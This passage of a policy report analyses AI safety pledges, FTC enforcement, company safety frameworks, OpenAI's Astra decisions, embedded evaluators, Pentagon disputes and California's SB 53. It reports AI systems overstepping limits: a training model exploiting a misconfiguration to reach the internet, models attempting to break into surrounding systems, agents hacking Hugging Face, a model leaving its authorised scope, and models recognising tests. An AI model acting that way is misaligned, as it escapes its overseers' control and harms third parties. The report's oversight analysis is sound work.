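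The company could also argue that it made the promise to the government and that customers didn't rely on that promise. The FTC generally presumes that an explicit advertising claim is material, but a pledge made at the White House isn't obviously an advertisement. The answer may depend on whether the company repeated the promise in its marketing. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might well care whether outsiders had tested them.

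When a campaigner sued Nike under California law over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, Nike made the related argument that it was taking part in a public debate, which the constitution protects more strongly than advertising. In 2002 California's Supreme Court decided that the statements could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to potential customers. The parties settled before a trial, so no court decided whether the statements were false. An AI company sued over a safety pledge could expect a similar dispute over whether the pledge is commercial speech.

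The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. From 2000 to 2015, American companies could join Safe Harbor, a scheme in which they promised to handle Europeans' personal data according to set principles. The FTC treated false claims about Safe Harbor as deception and brought dozens of cases, mostly against companies that still claimed to be members after their certification had lapsed. A lapse is much easier to prove than a failure to follow the principles, and most of the AI pledges have no certification that could lapse.

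A pledge that says "We believe each company should" makes no claim about what a company does, so failing to hire an auditor probably wouldn't make the pledge deceptive. A company that missed the Seoul deadline had broken its word, but it hadn't deceived anyone who could look for the missing document. The most promising deception cases would involve a precise false claim about something customers can't see, such as a company saying it has tested for a danger when it hasn't.

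Deception law is hardest on companies that promise something specific, so companies have an awkward incentive to sign nothing or insist on vague wording. Lawyers who expected the FTC to enforce the Accord would have had good reason to prefer the word "should".

The ban on unfair practices partly makes up for this because it doesn't depend on a promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the FTC to use this rule against the Wyndham hotel group, whose weak computer security had let hackers steal customers' payment details. A careless AI developer might face a similar claim, but a dangerous test that happened to hurt nobody might not meet the injury requirement.

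### What the FTC can order

The FTC usually responds to a company's first offence by ordering it to stop the deception, rather than by fining it. Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can face civil penalties, which in 2025 were up to $53,088 per violation.

Facebook went through both stages. The FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order that required independent audits every two years but included no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. An AI company that broke a safety pledge would probably also get a similar order, without a fine, for its first breach, which would be inadequate if that breach caused a disaster.

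In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use its power to seek injunctions in federal court to obtain refunds for consumers. The agency can still get refunds more slowly, by first winning its own administrative case and then showing a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

FTC orders can cover a company's technology as well as its advertising. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos, destroy the models it had built with those photos. An order over an AI safety promise could require an independent assessor, regular reports and a documented testing programme. The promise would then meet most of the CFIUS test, because an outsider would check compliance and a breach would cost the company money.

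### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency confirmed the investigation publicly on 30 September, the day after the Accord. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that it covers possible unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, so the agency could use either the unfairness or the deception part of the law. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC had not yet said whether it had found any violations or what action might follow.

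The FTC has since sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards. It also wants some of their marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives, according to an Axios report relayed by Engadget. Other AI companies are due to receive demands later.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The subpoenas could also uncover test results and incident reports that the companies never published.

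The investigation may not concern any of the four pledges, and it is still at the early stage of gathering documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, so he helps promote the industry his agency is investigating.

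## The companies' own safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, but each company still decides for itself whether a model has reached the framework's limits. In August 2026, OpenAI had to consider its strictest limit for the first time, for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's decisions over the following two months are the best evidence so far of what a framework can make a company do.

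### From a dangerous ability to a halt

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks only AI abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The three it tracks are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each risk area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process through connected equipment with no person involved.

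OpenAI then tests the model, starting with automated tests. For each one, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, can check the result. The company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It also treats every result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw that ability out.

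A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three abilities, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Some thresholds are much easier to apply than others. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". An expert could test for this, though people may disagree about what counts as new.

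Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reached the cybersecurity level if it gave attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". No test score can show whether a model has reached that level, because the additional harm depends on how many attackers there are and what they would have managed without the model.

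One threshold in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was a model's ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company could test a model on a junior researcher's tasks, but outsiders don't know what those tasks are.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision, appoints the group's members, and can act without consulting them. A committee of the board reviews these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

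Changes to the framework follow the same route, so the executives it is supposed to restrain can rewrite it unless the board objects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, but says only that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group.

It is also unclear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

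Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with each new version, showing what has changed. The company issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

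Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, plans for dealing with a dangerous model went to internal councils. Version 3.1 added a section on governance, which the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls thin. The analysis finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. The same could be said of the other two frameworks, since neither lets an outsider block a release.

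### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

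Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face the month before, but the attack affected OpenAI's training. On 18 August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

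OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence. In one test, Astra found and used two flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. In others, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it.

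In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the big training run four days earlier. The release began two days after the announcement, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI based its case for the safeguards on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one in twelve got past Astra's refusals, although OpenAI has other filters behind them. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best followed its instructions and restrictions.

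On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

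The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited Astra as an example of how it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards.

Much of this went beyond what the framework demanded:

| What OpenAI did | Whether the framework required it |
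|---|---|
| Tested Astra before release | Yes |
| Tightened security when Critical looked possible | Yes, if it expected Astra to reach Critical |
| Announced the finding on 7 August | No, since disclosure is due only with major releases |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | No rule calls for a pause after an incident |
| Held back its largest training run | In part: Critical models need safeguards during development, but OpenAI judges when they are sufficient |
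| Restricted access to Astra's cyber abilities | In part: some sufficient safeguard was necessary, and OpenAI chose this one |
| Stopped work for 11 days in September | No, since a failed safeguard calls for a review, not a pause |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Only if OpenAI judged the safeguards insufficient |

OpenAI may not have followed its strictest rule, the one on halting development. The April 2025 framework describes safeguards for High models but contains no Critical standard, and some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI can reply that it had worked out the necessary safeguards internally, and that the rule only requires it to specify them, not to publish them. If so, nobody outside the company can tell whether it complied.

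OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still only planning the update on 18 August, when Astra might already have been at Critical for weeks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

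### How the companies loosened their limits

Anthropic used to have the clearest promise to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. The May 2025 version still allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds or already had the required safeguards.

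Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy on 24 February, dropping the promise to pause. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The policy replaces the old promise with a "roadmap" of safety goals, published reports on the risks of its models, outside reviews of some of those reports, and a list of measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt.

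Anthropic's main reason was that stopping while others carried on might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and a careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, replied in the same article that danger could now build up gradually, without any one moment that sets off an alarm. Under the old policy, crossing a threshold forced a decision. The exception for competitors is a further problem because Anthropic's promise to delay no longer applies when a rival is close behind, which is when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners.

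OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, after previously ruling out anything above medium. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so this change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, which mattered more. It said it would deal with political manipulation through its terms of use and by monitoring use of its models. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for its legal duties, does cover harmful manipulation.

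Fortune also reported that OpenAI might release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The text of the framework is narrower. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must first:

- rigorously confirm what the rival has done
- conclude that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk
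- announce the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share evidence of this

OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions. The last condition is also easy to meet if the rival has hardly any safeguards, since almost any safeguards would be more protective. OpenAI argues that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, its own restrictions prevent less harm. That is true of a model anyone can download, but less true of one that a rival can still withdraw or restrict.

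*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. The commentary does find the framework's structure more sensible than the old one's, and it welcomes the attention to models that misbehave inside the company.

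The companies could avoid the problem of stopping alone by agreeing on shared limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in a post that InfoCom covered in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass one of these limits. OpenAI says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards.

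The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without appearing to approach the limits.

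Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. Both companies therefore did more than their frameworks required, but either could reverse its choice without breaking a promise.

### Outside grades

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has assessed the frameworks in the most detail. In ratings published in July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos later explained the method and extended it to twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Their 65 criteria are drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries and fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

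The companies' scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight companies in six areas, including their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The institute isn't neutral, since it called for a pause in advanced AI development in 2023, but a panel of experts assigned the grades, and the index's ranking of the three companies is close to SaferAI's.

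These grades came before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which would presumably lower its SaferAI score. SaferAI also grades what a company has written, so a detailed framework can score well even if the company ignores it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord, which has weaker language on outside auditors.

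External evaluators had often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers come from models that only the company's staff use, and others from weak procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every model. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from the use of embedded evaluators, but the attack did happen during internal testing.

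Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

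METR is a stronger choice of evaluator. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Anthropic's conditions for independence include that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

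In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. Evaluators depend on such conversations to learn how a company really works.

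On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

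Apollo's agreement gives it some protection. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each organisation access "based on what each evaluation needs", whereas an employee might come across a problem that nobody had thought to investigate. The company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger September pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a possible retreat from that pledge.

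## Limits on military and intelligence use

Armed forces and intelligence agencies give outsiders far less access than AI companies give embedded evaluators, who can talk to company staff. They mostly check their own compliance with limits they wrote themselves. Even the EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses. The United States has published several self-imposed limits, and in early 2026 Anthropic fought to keep two limits of its own in its terms for the Pentagon.

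### The review for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. US policy does not prohibit the military from developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander who sends a drone to attack any enemy radar in a given area for an hour may already have exercised enough judgment.

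Most autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice:

| Stage | Who must approve | What they must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows for human judgement and keeps attacks within the intended time and area; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
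| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests show that the weapon is reliable in realistic conditions; safeguards, training and a final legal review are in place |

Some weapons are exempt, including supervised defensive systems such as shipboard guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive all but the legal part of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver is most likely to be used during a war, when commanders most want new weapons quickly and are most likely to use them.

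In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The outlet saw two possible explanations, and the public couldn't tell which was true. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, which would mean the military had been cautious, or some had met them and received waivers, which would mean it had bypassed its own rule.

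### The national security list of 2024

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a list of things that national security agencies must not use AI to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the rules also cover "high-impact" uses and uses that affect federal staff. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibits using AI to:

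1. profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
2. unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer
3. unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion
4. infer someone's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason
5. infer traits such as religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
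6. estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
7. make the final decision on a person's immigration status
8. issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
9. remove human beings from actions critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons

The first item forbids tracking only when it is done "solely" because of protected activity, so an agency can avoid the ban by citing one other reason. The second and third items use the word "unlawfully", so they forbid only what was already illegal. The items on immigration, intelligence reports and nuclear weapons are much clearer. The list does not forbid mass surveillance or autonomous weapons as such.

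It is unclear whether the list still binds anyone. The White House wrote it to carry out Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and then ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. But the revocation didn't automatically cancel the separate national security memorandum behind the list.

### Nuclear weapons and the UN talks

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time US and Chinese leaders had said so together. The statement covers only that decision, so an AI system could still assess whether an attack is under way and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to accept or reject its advice. Neither country gained a right to inspect the other's command systems.

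Countries are discussing a wider set of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts blinding lasers and some incendiary weapons. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The drafts would ban weapons that can't be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the rest.

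The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In November 2025, 156 countries in a General Assembly committee voted for a resolution urging the group to finish its work. The United States and Russia voted against it.

A ban could not have been in force by December 2026, even with full agreement at the review conference. States would first have to negotiate a protocol to the convention, and the protocol would take effect six months after 20 of them had accepted it.

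### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and other uses that Anthropic restricts for ordinary customers, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

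Anthropic couldn't enforce either limit by technical means. It supplied a finished model, and after that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model, or switch it off. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything. If an official had used Claude to search Americans' records in bulk, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone told it.

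The Pentagon had accepted this arrangement. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of them.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about millions of people and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of each person's life.

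### What the government did

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it on security grounds. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

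Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation came on 4 March, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The dispute was over the terms of the next agreement, and nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking its contract. The buyer could choose other suppliers and use powers that no private customer has.

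### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws. The California case concerned a law that addresses the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law was aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version. Yet on 4 March, the day the designation arrived, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had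 told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by two votes to one under a 2018 procurement law. The law also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority read those words as not requiring a bad motive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

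Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

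The majority's fear had some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it, which should catch obvious refusals, though perhaps not subtle ones. The larger problem is that every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading, a future defense secretary could probably apply the label to any of them.

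For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

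### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The same month, Axios reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic and published some of the terms. They allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons. That restriction applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass its review. OpenAI said the contract fixes these rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen them by rewriting the directive. The version in force at signing already included the waiver for urgent need.

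After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also planned to run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved. If that works as described, OpenAI has a chance of noticing misuse, which Anthropic lacked. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he was not a neutral observer, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won the work.

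In practice, the contracts differ in who defines the limit. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even if they were legal, whereas OpenAI's terms on weapons mostly repeat the government's rules and add some ways to monitor how its models are used.

### Why checking is hardest here

Military and intelligence work is mostly classified, so outsiders usually learn of a breach from a leak. What counts as "lawful" can also be secret. Americans learned only from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 that the government interpreted a counterterrorism law as allowing it to collect records of most of their phone calls. A secret court had repeatedly approved the programme, but in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause would have had no grounds to object.

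Inspectors general and congressional committees can see classified material, but they depend on agencies to give them a full account. In Anthropic's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had neglected safeguards meant to restrain the secretary. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his six identical letters to committees.

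These failures became public because a rich company had a contract to lose and could afford to sue. People under secret surveillance can seldom sue over it. In 2013, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was watching them.

A contract could allow better checking, for example by letting a security-cleared inspector sample the prompts every three months and report any prohibited use to both sides and to Congress. It would be harder to agree on how to respond to a violation. The obvious remedy is for the supplier to withdraw its model, but the Pentagon cited losing a model in the middle of an operation as one of the dangers when it excluded Anthropic.

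### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving these limits to elected governments is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A company that can forbid surveillance today could, under different owners, forbid helping an ally that most voters want to defend. Private limits can also interfere with operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

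Anthropic's defenders reply that refusing to sell isn't the same as governing. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business. The dispute is over whether a company may attach conditions to a sale. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and so did employees of OpenAI and Google.

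The reply is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to say that its product isn't reliable enough for a task, and buyers of aircraft engines routinely accept such limits. Whether the government should be able to analyse Americans' data in bulk is a political question, on which Anthropic has no special authority. But the demand for "all lawful uses" came from a memorandum signed by one cabinet member, not from Congress.

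In February the Pentagon's spokesman also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is true, Congress could write both limits into law without restricting the military much. That would answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic, although the Pentagon would still do most of the compliance checks itself.

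## California's disclosure law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

The Pentagon checks its own compliance mostly in secret, but California's SB 53 requires larger AI companies to publish the limits they write for themselves and lets the attorney general sue if they break them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and in November it sued OpenAI under much older laws.

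### Which developers and which dangers

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Following the veto, Newsom convened a working group to devise a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for lawmakers, *SB 53* (2025).

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

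SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. Only large developers can be fined under the law, up to a maximum of $1 million, so a start-up that trains a huge model before it has much revenue can't be fined under it for ignoring its duties.

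To count as catastrophic under SB 53, a risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
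- evading the control of its developer or user

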